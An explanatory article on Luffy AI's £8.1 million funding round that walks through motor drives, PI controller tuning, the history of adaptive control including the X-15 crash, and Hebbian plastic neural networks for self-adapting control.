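# Luffy AI's £8.1 million funding round and self-tuning control of electric motors

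## How industrial electric motors are controlled

Luffy AI is a British company that develops small neural networks for controlling industrial machines. On 7 July 2026 it announced an £8.1 million Series A, usually a young company's first large investment round after seed funding (Tech.eu, *Luffy secures £8.1M to scale real-time adaptive control technology*, 2026). Its networks run inside the electronics that control industrial motors, and the company says they let a motor tune itself to the pump, fan or conveyor it turns without a specialist engineer on site (The Next Web, *Luffy AI raises £8.1M to put self-tuning AI inside…*, 2026). To see what needs tuning and why a plant would otherwise need an engineer to do it, it helps to know how motors and their electronics work.

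### The motor and the drive

An alternating-current (AC) motor has a fixed ring of copper windings, called the stator, and a core that rotates inside it, called the rotor. Three alternating currents, each a third of a cycle behind the last, flow through the stator and produce a magnetic field that rotates around the ring. In an induction motor, the most common type in industry, this rotating field induces currents in the rotor. Those currents create a second magnetic field, and the force between the two fields turns the shaft. The rotor must turn slightly slower than the field, a difference called slip, because at the same speed it would experience no change in the field and carry no current. A permanent-magnet motor instead has magnets on its rotor, which turns at the same speed as the field.

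Speed therefore depends on the frequency of the supply. The field turns at 60·f/p revolutions per minute, where f is the frequency in hertz and p is the number of pairs of magnetic poles the windings form. The Swiss engineering company ABB reproduces the nameplate of a 30-kilowatt induction motor in its *ACS880 drives with primary control program, quick start-up guide* (2012). The motor's rated speed is 1,475 revolutions per minute at 50 hertz and 1,770 at 60. With two pole pairs, the field turns at 1,500 and 1,800, so the slip is a little under 2% at both frequencies.

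A motor wired straight to the grid runs at one nearly fixed speed, whatever the job requires. Plants with such motors adjust the flow of water or air with throttles, dampers and valves, according to *Motor Drives*, a booklet from the American chip maker Analog Devices. A variable-frequency drive, or simply a drive, is an electronic unit that lets the motor's speed vary, often saving a lot of electricity. Inside it, a rectifier turns the mains supply into direct current, a bank of capacitors smooths that current, and an inverter chops it into pulses with transistors that switch on and off, usually 5,000 to 20,000 times a second. Wider pulses give a higher average voltage. The motor's windings resist quick changes in current, so they smooth the pulses into a much slower wave of current. The drive sets the motor's speed and torque, or turning force, by shaping that wave.

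Most industrial motors still have no drive. Analog Devices puts the share with drives at about one in six in one chapter of the booklet and at 20% to 30% in another.

### Three loops, one inside another

The simplest drives work without feedback. The user sets a speed, the drive raises the frequency and voltage together, and the rotor follows with a small slip. Many pumps and fans run this way. Conveyors, winding machines and extruders need closer control, so their drives use control loops, which repeatedly measure a quantity, compare it with its target and make a correction.

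The innermost loop controls current, and in effect torque, which depends directly on current. The drive samples the current at the midpoint of the switching cycle, when the reading equals the cycle's average, so switching ripple doesn't distort it. In field-oriented (or vector) control, the drive also times the currents to keep the stator's field at right angles to the rotor's, which gives the most torque per ampere.

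The speed loop sits around the current loop. It compares the shaft's speed with a target and sets the torque that the current loop must deliver. The drive either estimates the speed or derives it from a position sensor on the motor. The outermost loop controls the process that the motor serves. If a pump has to hold a pipe at 4 bar, for instance, the process loop uses readings from a pressure sensor to raise or lower the target speed. Robots and machine tools have a position loop instead.

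Siemens' *G130 List Manual* (2016) lists preset timings for all three loops. The timings below apply to a vector drive with a rated switching frequency of 2 or 4 kilohertz.

| Loop | Measures | Sets | Cycle time | Updates per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Motor current | Voltage pulses | 0.25 ms | 4,000 |
| Speed | Shaft speed | Target torque | 1 ms | 1,000 |
| Process | Pressure, flow or level | Target speed | 4 ms | 250 |

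Other drives are faster. Schneider Electric's *Control Loop* describes servo drives (drives for precise, rapid motion) whose current loop runs 8,000 or 16,000 times a second. The fastest Siemens servo preset updates both current and speed 32,000 times a second. The process controller described in ABB's *ACS880 primary control program Firmware manual* runs every 2 milliseconds. According to an engineer's reply in *motor control loop sampling time*, a thread on a chip maker's support forum, the established rule of thumb is to run the current loop five to ten times as fast as the loops outside it, but newer chips can run them all at the same rate.

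The spacing makes design easier because the current loop has several cycles to reach one torque target before the speed loop issues the next. An engineer designing the speed loop can therefore treat torque as if it arrived at once. At 10,000 updates a second, the chip has 100 microseconds for each round of calculation. Analog Devices warns that if the chip overruns, control fails and the inverter's faulty switching often destroys the motor. Any new software in the inner loops must therefore always finish on time.

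### The PI controller

Most of these loops use the same short formula, the proportional-integral or PI controller:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt

Here e is the error (the target minus the measured value), and u is the controller's output, which is a torque in a speed loop. The integral is the sum of the error so far. Kp and Ki are fixed numbers called gains, and tuning a PI controller means choosing them.

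Suppose boxes land on a conveyor and slow the belt. The first term immediately adds torque in proportion to the shortfall in speed. This term alone cannot fully restore the speed, because its extra torque would disappear along with the shortfall, so the belt settles slightly below its target speed. The second term keeps growing as long as any shortfall remains. Once the belt is back at its target speed, the second term stops growing and holds its value, which now equals the extra torque the boxes require.

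In *Teaching Your PI Controller to Behave (Part I)* (2015), the Texas Instruments engineer Dave Wilson retells the usual account of how PI control began. In the early 1920s Nicolas Minorsky, who was designing automatic steering for the US Navy, watched how a helmsman held a course. A correction proportional to the error described the helmsman's actions well enough in calm water but not in a steady gale, so Minorsky added the integral term to account for the difference.

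The integral can also cause a problem called windup. If something keeps the speed away from its target for a while, such as the motor reaching its current limit, the sum of past errors keeps growing. Once the speed can respond again, it badly overshoots the target while the sum falls back. Drives therefore cap the sum or stop it from growing while the motor is at its limit.

Larger gains correct errors faster but bring the loop nearer to instability. Wilson writes that most engineers set the gains by "hit or miss", though he argues that a few rules would be enough. To apply them to the current loop, the designer needs only the motor's electrical properties, which come with the motor and change little. The speed loop is harder to tune because its gains also depend on the combined inertia of the motor and the load, as Texas Instruments (2013) points out in a guide for designers who use its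 motor-control chips. The maker of a drive cannot know what load a customer will attach.

### Commissioning

Supplying the missing information on site is a large part of commissioning, the work of setting up and testing a drive before normal use. Under ABB's start-up guide, only a qualified electrician may do this work. The electrician checks that starting the motor will not endanger anyone, and uncouples the driven machine if turning the wrong way could damage it. The electrician then enters the supply voltage and the current, voltage, frequency, speed and power shown on the motor's nameplate. Next, the drive does an identification run, energising the motor and measuring its characteristics, preferably with the shaft turning freely. The electrician then confirms the direction of rotation, assigns the signals that start the motor and set its speed, chooses how quickly it may speed up and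 slow down, and enters limits for speed, current and torque.

Drives perform the identification run because nameplates are a rough guide. Manufacturers use different materials, and two motors of the same model differ within manufacturing tolerances, according to *Which frequency inverter fits your motor?*, by the Danish drive maker Danfoss. Danfoss's drives measure the motor at standstill in under three seconds.

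ABB's drives also have an autotune routine for the load. The drive accelerates and brakes the motor and machine several times, estimates their inertia from the response, and saves the resulting gains in its settings. The user can still adjust these gains, and ABB includes a curve for a manually tuned controller that responds better than the automatically tuned one. A drive that tunes itself once, on command, is therefore an ordinary product. The gains it sets are right for the load that was on the shaft during the test.

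Many customers hand the whole job to the manufacturer. Danfoss' *DrivePro® Start-up* describes a service in which an engineer inspects the installation, fine-tunes the settings to the application, tests the drive and motor, trains the maintenance staff and writes a report. The price depends partly on how far the engineer has to travel, and Danfoss gives a discount for several drives on one site, so the cost per drive is probably highest for a single unit in a remote place. Luffy AI hopes to make the engineer's work unnecessary.

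### Why the right settings depend on the load

A short calculation shows what happens when the load changes and the gains do not. It follows the model in Aalto Electric Drives' *Speed Control*, part of the documentation of a motor-control simulator from Aalto University in Finland. The model assumes a stiff shaft, negligible friction and a current loop that delivers torque instantly. Let J be the total moment of inertia, which measures how strongly the motor and load resist a change in speed, and let ω be the speed. Newton's law for rotation is then

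J·dω/dt = motor torque − load torque

With a PI controller supplying the motor torque, the behaviour of the whole loop depends on the polynomial J·s² + Kp·s + Ki, in which s is the variable that engineers use to turn differential equations into algebra. A weight on a spring with a shock absorber obeys an equation of the same form. Its damping, the number that determines whether it settles smoothly or bounces, is

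damping = Kp / (2·√(Ki·J))

At 1.0 or above, the speed does not oscillate. Below 1.0, it swings back and forth around its target before settling, and lower values produce more pronounced swings.

Aalto Electric Drives' example sets Kp to 2αJ and Ki to α²J, where α is the designer's desired speed of response. Putting these gains into the formula gives a damping of exactly 1.0. If J then grows while the gains stay the same, damping falls in inverse proportion to the square root of J. The table gives two more consequences of the same equations for a standard PI controller after a sudden change in target speed.

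| Inertia | Damping | Overshoot, as a share of the change in speed | Time for the disturbance to die away |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tuned | 1.0 | 14% | 1× |
| Doubled | 0.71 | 21% | 2× |
| Quadrupled | 0.5 | 30% | 4× |
| Ten times | 0.32 | 43% | 10× |

The overshoot in the first row comes from the integral, not from oscillation. With no friction or load torque, the motor needs no torque once it reaches its new speed, so the integral has to return to zero, which it can do only if the speed spends some time above the target. A variant of the controller that treats the target and the measurement separately avoids the overshoot, but it also needs the right value of J.

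Changes on this scale are common in some machines. In Machine Design's *20 Minute Tune-Up* (2000), George Ellis, an engineer at the motor maker Kollmorgen, gives the examples of a motor releasing the workpiece it was carrying, a roll growing as material winds onto it, and a robot's shoulder when the elbow extends. In Ellis's simulation of a well-tuned speed loop, a tenfold rise in inertia produced overshoot and ringing, and raising the gain tenfold restored the original response. A fall in inertia can be worse. Ellis's loop became unstable when total inertia dropped below about a tenth of the value it was tuned for, and in that example a tenth is the inertia of the motor without its load. The formula above doesn't predict this instability because it leaves out the small delays in real loops, and so suggests that a lighter load only adds damping.

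Engineers can reduce the problem in several ways, all with drawbacks. A bigger motor makes the load a smaller part of the total inertia. In Ellis's example, a motor with ten times the inertia cuts the tenfold change to a factor of 5.7. Low gains tolerate more variation but slow the motor's response. If the machine can calculate its own inertia, for instance from the diameter of a roll, it can adjust the gains to match. This common technique, called gain scheduling, fails when nobody can predict or measure the load.

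This applies to some of Luffy's first markets more than others. The calculation fits a loaded conveyor well. A pump or fan has nearly the same rotating mass all its life, and if its drive works without feedback, there is no speed loop to tune. However, the system around the pump or fan changes. Opening a valve downstream alters how much the pressure moves for a given change in speed, which can make the process loop's gains unsuitable, much as a change in inertia does to the speed loop's gains.

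### What a neural network has to fit into

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small calculations of the same kind. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sum through a fixed curve and sends the result to other units. The weights determine what the network does, and training adjusts them until its outputs are good enough. In most networks, the weights then stay fixed. A network for motor control might take in the target speed, the measured speed and the current, and output either a torque or a new pair of gains for a PI controller.

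Such a network has to run at the edge, meaning on or beside the machine, because a message to a remote data centre and back commonly takes tens of milliseconds, while the speed loop in the Siemens drive runs every millisecond.

But computing power is scarce at the edge. The control loops of a typical drive run on a microcontroller, a cheap chip that combines a processor with its memory. It usually has tens or hundreds of kilobytes of memory, compared with many gigabytes in a laptop. One controller discussed in *Odrive PID update frequency?*, a thread on a motor-controller maker's forum, has a 168-megahertz processor, which allows 42,000 clock ticks in a 250-microsecond current-control cycle. A PI controller needs only a few multiplications, and field-oriented control needs considerably more. The same electronics must also handle communications, fault monitoring and safety functions such as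 cutting off torque in an emergency.

A network with 1,000 weights, at four bytes each, takes up 4 kilobytes and needs roughly 1,000 multiplications per run, which these chips can easily handle. The language models behind chatbots have billions of weights, but even a network with a million would take up 4 megabytes, more than most of these chips have, and could not finish running within the control cycle.

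## Self-tuning controllers before neural networks, 1950s to 1990s

Aircraft designers faced the problem of changing loads before makers of motor drives did. A fast aircraft's control surfaces have a strong effect in dense air near the ground and very little at high altitude, so no single set of controller gains suits a whole flight. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces early work on adaptive control, in which a controller changes its own settings during operation, mainly to autopilots. In 1957, Drenick and Shahbender borrowed the word "adaptation" from biology to describe a control system that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to perform better.

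### The MIT rule

In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a formula for making the adjustments. The designer first writes down a reference model, which is an equation for how the machine ought to respond to commands. The controller runs this model alongside the real machine and takes the difference between the two outputs as the error e. An outer loop then changes a setting θ in the ordinary controller so as to shrink e. Engineers call this arrangement model-reference adaptive control, and the formula for θ became known as the MIT rule:

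dθ/dt = −k·e·(∂e/∂θ)

Here k sets the speed of adaptation, and ∂e/∂θ is how much the error would change if θ rose slightly. The rule changes θ in the direction that reduces the squared error. For example, if the error is positive and a higher θ would increase it, the rule lowers θ.

Take a machine whose speed is 0.5 times its input. The controller multiplies each command r by θ, and the model asks for a speed equal to r, so the right value of θ is 2. The error is then (0.5θ − 1)·r, its slope is 0.5r, and the rule becomes

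dθ/dt = −0.25·k·r²·(θ − 2)

θ moves towards 2 from either side and stops there. The designer needs to know only the sign of the 0.5 in the slope, because its size can be absorbed into k. The r² is more awkward, because doubling the command makes θ adapt four times as fast, and with no command it doesn't adapt.

Real machines, unlike this one, take time to respond. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that the MIT rule can make a loop unstable, especially when there is enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the setting. With a lag, θ keeps changing in response to an error that an earlier adjustment has already corrected, so it overshoots.

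### The X-15 crash

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. One of the three built carried an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which had a reference model but adapted differently. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how it worked. The controller compared the aircraft's rate of rotation with the model's and multiplied the difference by a gain. A higher gain made the aircraft follow the model more closely, so the controller kept raising the gain until the control loop began to oscillate, on the verge of instability, and lowered it whenever the oscillation exceeded a preset size. It therefore needed no measurements of the surrounding air.

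The system flew 65 times, and its response was nearly the same at essentially all flight conditions where the control surfaces had any effect. NASA also found that pilot commands and stray signals could lower the gain at the wrong moment, and that the gain sometimes exceeded the critical value, after which the aircraft's motions grew.

On 15 November 1967 the aircraft broke up and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. Barshi, Statler and Orr describe the sequence in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began arcing, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights, and ground control kept telling him that he looked good. The aircraft drifted sideways, passed its peak altitude and entered a spin. It came out of the spin into an inverted dive, and seven seconds later the adaptive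 controller began an oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate, 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

The controller did not start this chain of events, but Barshi and colleagues list its known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor. They blame management for not requiring environmental tests of the experiment, and the aircraft's design and ground control for failing to alert Adams to the danger. They attribute the destruction itself to the structural loads from the oscillation, and think Adams would probably have prevented it if he had switched the adaptive system off, as he was supposed to when he took manual control. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of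 a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and the MH-96 in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. When they modelled the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface, the simulated aircraft drifted, dived and oscillated in a similar way to Adams's. A modern adaptive controller recovered from the same fault. One simulated fault is not enough to support their conclusion that this controller would have brought every X-15 flight home safely, particularly as their model could not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin.

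### Self-tuning regulators

*On Self-Tuning Regulators* (Åström and Wittenmark, 1973) described a controller that uses no reference model. It estimates how the machine behaves and calculates its next control action from that estimate. According to *Adaptive Control* (2024), this paper coined the term "self-tuning".

In a simple case, let y be the speed's deviation from its target and u the controller's output, and suppose that the machine obeys

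next y = a·y + b·u + noise

The values of a and b are unknown, so the controller has to estimate them. At every sample it adds the latest measurement to its record of y and u, then finds the values of a and b that predict the record with the smallest sum of squared errors. It then sets u to −(a/b)·y, which cancels the predictable part of the next deviation and leaves only the noise, which no controller could have predicted. For example, if the current estimates are a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, a deviation of 10 calls for an output of −16.

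Åström and Wittenmark proved two theorems about the loop that results if the estimates settle down. Under the first, certain correlations in the remaining deviations vanish, which means the regulator has corrected every pattern of that kind. *Adaptive Control* dates full stability proofs to the end of the 1970s, and those proofs still required some ideal conditions. Industry was using self-tuning regulators before then, and *Theory and Applications of Self-Tuning Regulators* (Åström, Borisson and colleagues, 1977) reviewed industrial applications.

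Once the controller always sets u to −1.6y, the data determine only the combination a − 1.6b, so the method can no longer identify a and b separately. The Soviet engineer Feldbaum had described the general problem in 1960 under the name dual control. A controller that doesn't know how its machine responds has to control it while also testing it, and the two aims conflict.

### The Rohrs counterexample

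The stability proofs for model-reference control replaced the MIT rule with update rules built on Lyapunov's method, in which the designer finds a quantity, rather like energy, that can never increase. Suppose that the error obeys

de/dt = −c·e + b·(θ − θ*)·r

where b and c are positive and θ* is the right setting. Let the update rule be dθ/dt = −k·e·r, and define V = e² + (b/k)·(θ − θ*)². Differentiating V gives −2c·e², because the other terms cancel. V can therefore only fall or stay level, so neither the error nor the setting can run away.

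The cancellation requires the first equation to be exactly right, but every machine has fast behaviour that its designer left out of the equation, such as the twisting of a shaft or the delay in a sensor. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues showed how much damage these omissions can do in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983).

In the main example, the designer believes the machine is 2/(s + 1), a simple lag with a time constant of one second. The real machine also contains the factor 229/(s² + 30s + 229), roughly equivalent to two more lags of about a fifteenth of a second each. The controller outputs ky·y + kr·r and adapts both ky and kr. If the designer were right, ky = −1 and kr = 1.5 would make the closed loop match the reference model. The real machine isn't hard to control with fixed settings, since its equations give a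 stable loop for any constant ky between about −17 and 0.5. The simulations with adaptation switched on gave the following results.

| Target | Disturbance in the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output appears to settle, ky drifts, then unstable |
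| 0 | Constant 3 | Output settles off target, ky drifts, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second), the two extra lags bring the loop's total delay to half a cycle, so each correction reinforces the swing it was meant to oppose. The loop became violently unstable while both settings were still at values that would have been safe if held constant.

The slow drift has another cause. The update rule multiplies the error by a measured signal and adds up the result over time. A sinusoidal disturbance in the measurement appears in both the error and the signal, so their product contains the square of a sine wave. That square averages a half rather than zero, so the sum keeps growing. A smaller disturbance only delays the instability. Rohrs and colleagues gave the 60-hertz hum of the American mains as an everyday example of such a disturbance, and concluded that existing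 adaptive algorithms "cannot be considered as serious practical alternatives" to other methods.

### How engineers responded

The constant target is part of the problem. At a steady speed, the machine in the example matches its model whenever 2kr = 1 − 2ky. The intended settings, ky = −1 and kr = 1.5, satisfy this, but so do ky = −17 and kr = 17.5, which put the machine at the edge of instability. Both pairs give the same steady error, so a disturbance can push the settings along the line between them.

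If the target also varies, it adds a second condition that only one pair of settings satisfies. Control engineers call an input "persistently exciting" if it varies enough to determine every setting. The variation has to be slow enough for the simple model to hold and strong enough to outweigh the disturbances. This is hard to arrange for some motors. A pump holding a pipe at 4 bar provides little variation, and its owner may not want to vary the pressure just to tune the controller.

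Another remedy is to change the update rule, and Annaswamy and Fradkov list many examples from 1979 to the early 1990s. One version has a dead zone, which stops adaptation while the error is no larger than the expected noise. The designer must know the size of the noise, and small errors go uncorrected. Another adds a leak, a term −σθ that constantly pulls the setting towards zero or some other safe value. This stops endless drift, but during quiet periods it also pulls the setting away from the right value. The designer can also confine the settings to a fixed range. In the Rohrs example, a suitable range would halt the slow drift, but it might not prevent the faster instability at 16.1 radians per second, which began with the settings well inside the safe range.

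NASA later put tighter limits on adaptation in the control system for its Space Launch System rocket. According to NASA (2015), the main controller has fixed gains, and an adaptive part makes it more responsive when the rocket strays too far from its course and less responsive when unwanted frequencies appear. NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 jet in 2013, flying more than 100 trajectories that imitated the rocket's flight.

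These measures made adaptive loops much safer, but engineers still found their safety margins harder to determine than those of a fixed PI loop. For a fixed loop, a standard calculation shows how much extra gain or delay it can take before it oscillates. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, a later MIT thesis, describes finding practically meaningful margins of this kind for adaptive systems as a long-standing open problem. It offers a solution for linear machines whose internal state the controller can measure.

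### The relay method

Much industrial equipment needs only a good set of gains at the start. Åström and Hägglund (1984), in *Automatic Tuning of Simple Regulators with Specifications on Phase and Amplitude Margins*, showed how to find these gains with a short test. The test automates a manual procedure that Ziegler and Nichols published in 1942, in which the engineer raises a proportional controller's gain until the loop oscillates steadily. The gain at that point is called the ultimate gain, and the oscillation's period is the ultimate period. Simple formulas convert these two values into PI settings. Doing this by hand is slow and risky, because a little too much gain makes the oscillation grow.

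For a speed loop, the relay version goes like this:

1. The drive holds the motor at a steady speed and replaces the PI controller with a relay, a switch with two positions. The relay adds a fixed amount d to the torque when the speed is below its target and subtracts d when it is above.
2. The machine responds with a delay, so the speed passes the target before it turns back. After a few cycles it swings steadily up and down.
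3. The drive measures the swing's amplitude a (from the middle to the peak) and its period.
4. It calculates the ultimate gain as 4d/(πa).
5. It works out the PI settings, removes the relay and returns to normal control.

The 4/π comes from the shape of the relay's output. A square wave of height d consists of a sine wave of height 4d/π and a series of faster, smaller ones, which the machine's inertia mostly smooths away. With d = 1, the main sine wave is 1.27 high. If the speed swings by 0.5, the machine has multiplied that wave by 0.5/1.27, or 0.39. To keep the oscillation going, a proportional controller would need to multiply the speed signal by the inverse of 0.39, so the ultimate gain is 4/(π·0.5), about 2.55.

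Ziegler and Nichols set a PI controller's gain to 0.45 times the ultimate gain and its integral time to the oscillation period divided by 1.2. For an ultimate gain of about 2.55 and a period of 0.2 seconds, the gain is about 1.15 and the integral time about 0.17 seconds. The integral gain Ki is the gain divided by the integral time, or roughly 6.9. These settings tend to make the loop oscillate before it settles. Åström and Hägglund instead calculated settings that leave a chosen margin before instability.

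The relay test and the X-15's controller both rely on finding the point at which a control loop starts to oscillate. The X-15's controller was designed to stay near that point for the whole flight. The relay test limits the size of the input to the machine and takes only a few cycles, after which a controller with lower gain takes over. The test requires little advance knowledge of the machine, so it suits equipment that ships before anyone knows what it will drive.

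As with any one-time tuning, a later change in the load can make the settings unsuitable. With the settings above, the loop stays stable until its gain roughly doubles. If the inertia on the shaft halves, a given torque changes the speed about twice as fast, which brings the loop close to oscillating again.

### What commercial drives came to do

Manufacturers of commercial drives mostly adopted tuning on command, such as the identification run and ABB's load autotune. Danfoss first offered its standstill measurement for induction motors and later extended it to permanent-magnet and synchronous reluctance motors, whose nameplate data are harder to interpret.

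Many drives also continuously adjust the motor's magnetic flux, reducing it at light load, while leaving the speed loop's gains unchanged. An induction motor's torque depends on the flux multiplied by the current in the rotor. Maintaining full flux takes current, which is wasteful when the load needs little torque. The drive therefore lowers the voltage, which weakens the field, and lets the rotor current rise a little to compensate. It may calculate the best flux from a model of the motor, or try small changes and keep those that reduce the power drawn. This saves some electricity but slows the response to a sudden increase in load, because the field takes time to build up again.

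Åström's lecture slides, *Adaptive Control* (2020), define automatic tuning as "tuning on demand". *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (2019) likewise separates methods that set up a controller and then stop from those that keep adapting. The techniques so far compare as follows.

| Technique | What it changes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Identification run | The drive's data about the motor | At commissioning |
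| Relay test or load autotune | Controller gains | On command |
| Gain scheduling | Controller gains | Continuously, by a formula or table prepared in advance |
| Flux reduction | The motor's magnetic field | Continuously, according to load |
| Model-reference control or self-tuning regulator | Controller settings | Continuously, from the machine's measured behaviour |

Kate Ronayne of BGF, the investment firm that led Luffy AI's funding round, told The Next Web that the company was disrupting an industry norm that "has stood for 100 years". The figure fits the PI controller, which dates from the early 1920s, but not the hand-tuned drive, because the transistors in a modern inverter date only from 1947 and drives can already tune themselves on command. Continuous adaptation isn't new either, since self-tuning regulators were in industrial use by 1977. Ronayne's statement is most accurate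 if it refers to what usually happens after commissioning, when a drive's speed-loop gains stay fixed until someone changes them or runs the tuning routine again.

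## Neural networks that keep changing in use, 1990s to 2026

Luffy AI calls its networks Neuroplastic AI and says they keep adapting after training. In neuroscience, plasticity means that connections between nerve cells strengthen or weaken with experience. In an artificial neural network, it means that a built-in rule changes the weights while the network is in use. A self-tuning regulator also changes its own parameters as it runs, but engineers derived its update rule from equations. The rules in plastic networks usually come from a computer search that tests many candidates in simulation.

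### Two timescales

The search for a learning rule is a form of neuroevolution, which designs neural networks by repeated variation and selection instead of gradient-based training. It takes place before the network is put to use. Once the network is running a machine, the fixed rule updates the weights at every step or every few steps, in response to the signals passing through the network.

The idea dates from about 1990. *Born to Learn* (Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi, 2018) describes how Chalmers used an evolutionary search that year to find a learning rule for networks that received the right answers as a teaching signal. In 20% of the runs, the search arrived at the delta rule, a learning formula that engineers had worked out by hand in 1960.

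*Evolution of Adaptive Synapses* (Urzelai and Floreano, 2001) then tested such networks on a small wheeled robot, which had to drive over a black patch to switch on a light and then wait beneath the light. The network had 12 neurons and 144 connections. Its evolved chromosome held five bits for each neuron: one for the sign of its signals, two to pick one of four learning rules and two to pick a learning rate. The chromosome was therefore 60 bits long and contained no weights. Every robot started with small random weights, moved at random, and updated the weights ten times a second. Slow learners lost points, so the search favoured fast ones. The adaptive robots did the task faster and better than robots with evolved fixed weights, and they still worked after a transfer from simulation to hardware and from one make of robot to another.

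Evolution is not the only way to find a rule. *AutoHebb* (2026) keeps the two timescales but uses gradient descent for the slow one.

### The Hebbian rule

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when both are active together. Much of the recent work uses a more general formula:

Δw = η(A·x·y + B·x + C·y + D)

Here w is the weight of a connection, Δw is the change in that weight, x is the activity of the sending unit, and y is the activity of the receiving unit. A sets the response to joint activity, B and C set the response to each unit's activity alone, and D is a constant added regardless of activity. The learning rate η scales the whole change.

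Suppose the search has produced η = 0.1, A = 0.5, B = −0.2, C = 0.3 and D = 0.05 for one connection, and that x is 0.8 and y is 0.5. The four terms are 0.20, −0.16, 0.15 and 0.05, which add up to 0.24. Multiplying by η gives a change of 0.024, so a weight of 0.300 becomes 0.324. At the next step the sending unit has slightly more influence on the receiving unit, which alters y and therefore the next change.

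Unlike the MIT rule, the formula contains no target or error, so it can be useful only if the network's inputs reflect whatever has changed. In a speed controller that takes in the target and measured speeds, a heavier load produces a larger and longer gap between the two. The gap changes the activity inside the network, which in turn changes the weights. These changes help only because the search discarded rules that made simulated machines run worse.

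Some researchers do feed in a measure of success, by multiplying each weight change by an extra signal. Weights then change a lot when the signal is strong and hardly at all when it is weak. Soltoggio and colleagues call this neuromodulation, after the brain chemicals that regulate learning. In one set of maze experiments they review, networks that could evolve such signals learned to follow a moving reward after fewer generations than networks that could not.

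The resemblance to brains is loose. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the best-known paper on these rules in 2020, but its summary of the reviews included the objection that the rules are hard to relate to biological ones.

### One cycle of evolution

That paper is Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*. Their simulated robot had four legs and eight joints, and its network had 12,288 connections, each with its own five rule values. One cycle of the search went as follows:

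1. The computer took the current set of 61,440 rule values and made 500 candidates by adding a little random noise to every value.
2. For each candidate it built a network with random weights between −0.1 and 0.1 and attached it to a simulated robot.
3. The robot ran for 1,000 steps. At each step the network read 28 numbers describing the robot's position and motion, set the joints and updated its weights. It never received a score.
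4. The computer scored the candidate by the distance walked, averaged over an intact robot and one with a damaged right front leg.
5. It moved every rule value in the direction that had gone with high scores. If candidates with a raised B walked farther on average than those with a lowered B, then B went up.
6. It threw away all the weights and returned to step 1 with the new rule values.

In symbols, step 5 is

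new h = h + (α/nσ)·Σ Fᵢ·εᵢ

where h is the set of rule values, εᵢ is the noise in candidate i, Fᵢ is that candidate's score, n is the number of candidates, σ is the size of the noise and α is the size of the step. One cycle takes about a million simulated steps.

Najarro and Risi used the same search to evolve ordinary fixed weights, then tested both kinds of network on a robot with a damaged left front leg. Neither kind had been trained with this damage. The table gives the average distance over 100 trials. A robot had to cover at least 100 units to count as walking.

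| Robot | In training? | Evolved rules | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Yes | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Right front leg damaged | Yes | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Left front leg damaged | No | 452 | 68 |

The plastic network kept walking after the new injury, at less than half its normal pace, while the fixed network covered almost no distance. On the two familiar bodies, the fixed network went 40% to 53% farther, so the ability to adapt came with worse performance there. The plastic network did better in a second task, driving a simulated car around randomly generated tracks, where it scored 872 and the fixed network scored 711.

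The walking results come from the best networks of a single evolutionary run, and performance on the unseen injury varied widely. That injury was also a mirror image of one in the training set. The fixed network had no memory of earlier steps, so the experiment compares plasticity with no adaptation, not with other ways of adapting.

The weights went from random values to good ones in only 30 to 80 steps. When Najarro and Risi set a third of them to zero mid-run, the network recovered within a few steps. Even 30 steps of random torque would hardly be acceptable in a motor drive, so a product would need sensible starting weights. *Why Evolve When You Can Adapt?* (2025) takes this approach with a simulated wheeled robot. Evolution sets the initial weights, and Hebbian changes adjust them once the robot is in use.

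### Later tests

Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks…*, tested the method on physical walking robots. They first evolved three kinds of network to control a simulated six-legged robot modelled on a dung beetle: plastic, fixed without memory and fixed with memory. All three did about equally well in simulation. On the physical robot, the best plastic network walked at about 7 centimetres a second, while the other two kinds barely moved in 20 seconds. A second robot, modelled on a gecko, was trained only on flat ground with an undamaged body. It walked at 12 centimetres a second on a flat floor, 6 on uneven wooden blocks, 5 with one leg locked and 4 with both front legs locked.

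Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano found the trade-off from 2020 again in *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (2026). They trained networks on a simulated four-legged robot that was either intact or had one front shin shortened, then tested them with a rear shin shortened instead. A fixed network trained with a standard gradient-based method did significantly better than the plastic networks on the training bodies, but the plastic networks, which had trained on six times as many simulated steps, did better on the new ones.

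A much larger experiment on simpler machines showed that the benefit of plasticity depends heavily on matching the rule to the network. In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026) generated 50,000 small networks and tested each on balancing a pole on a cart, using 75 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. About 95% of the networks were poor controllers, and plasticity helped them little. Among fairly good controllers, using the best combination for each network improved up to 93% of them. That combination varied between networks, however, and using a single one for all of them lost between 52% and 100% of the possible gain. Bad settings made some networks worse, most often those that already worked well.

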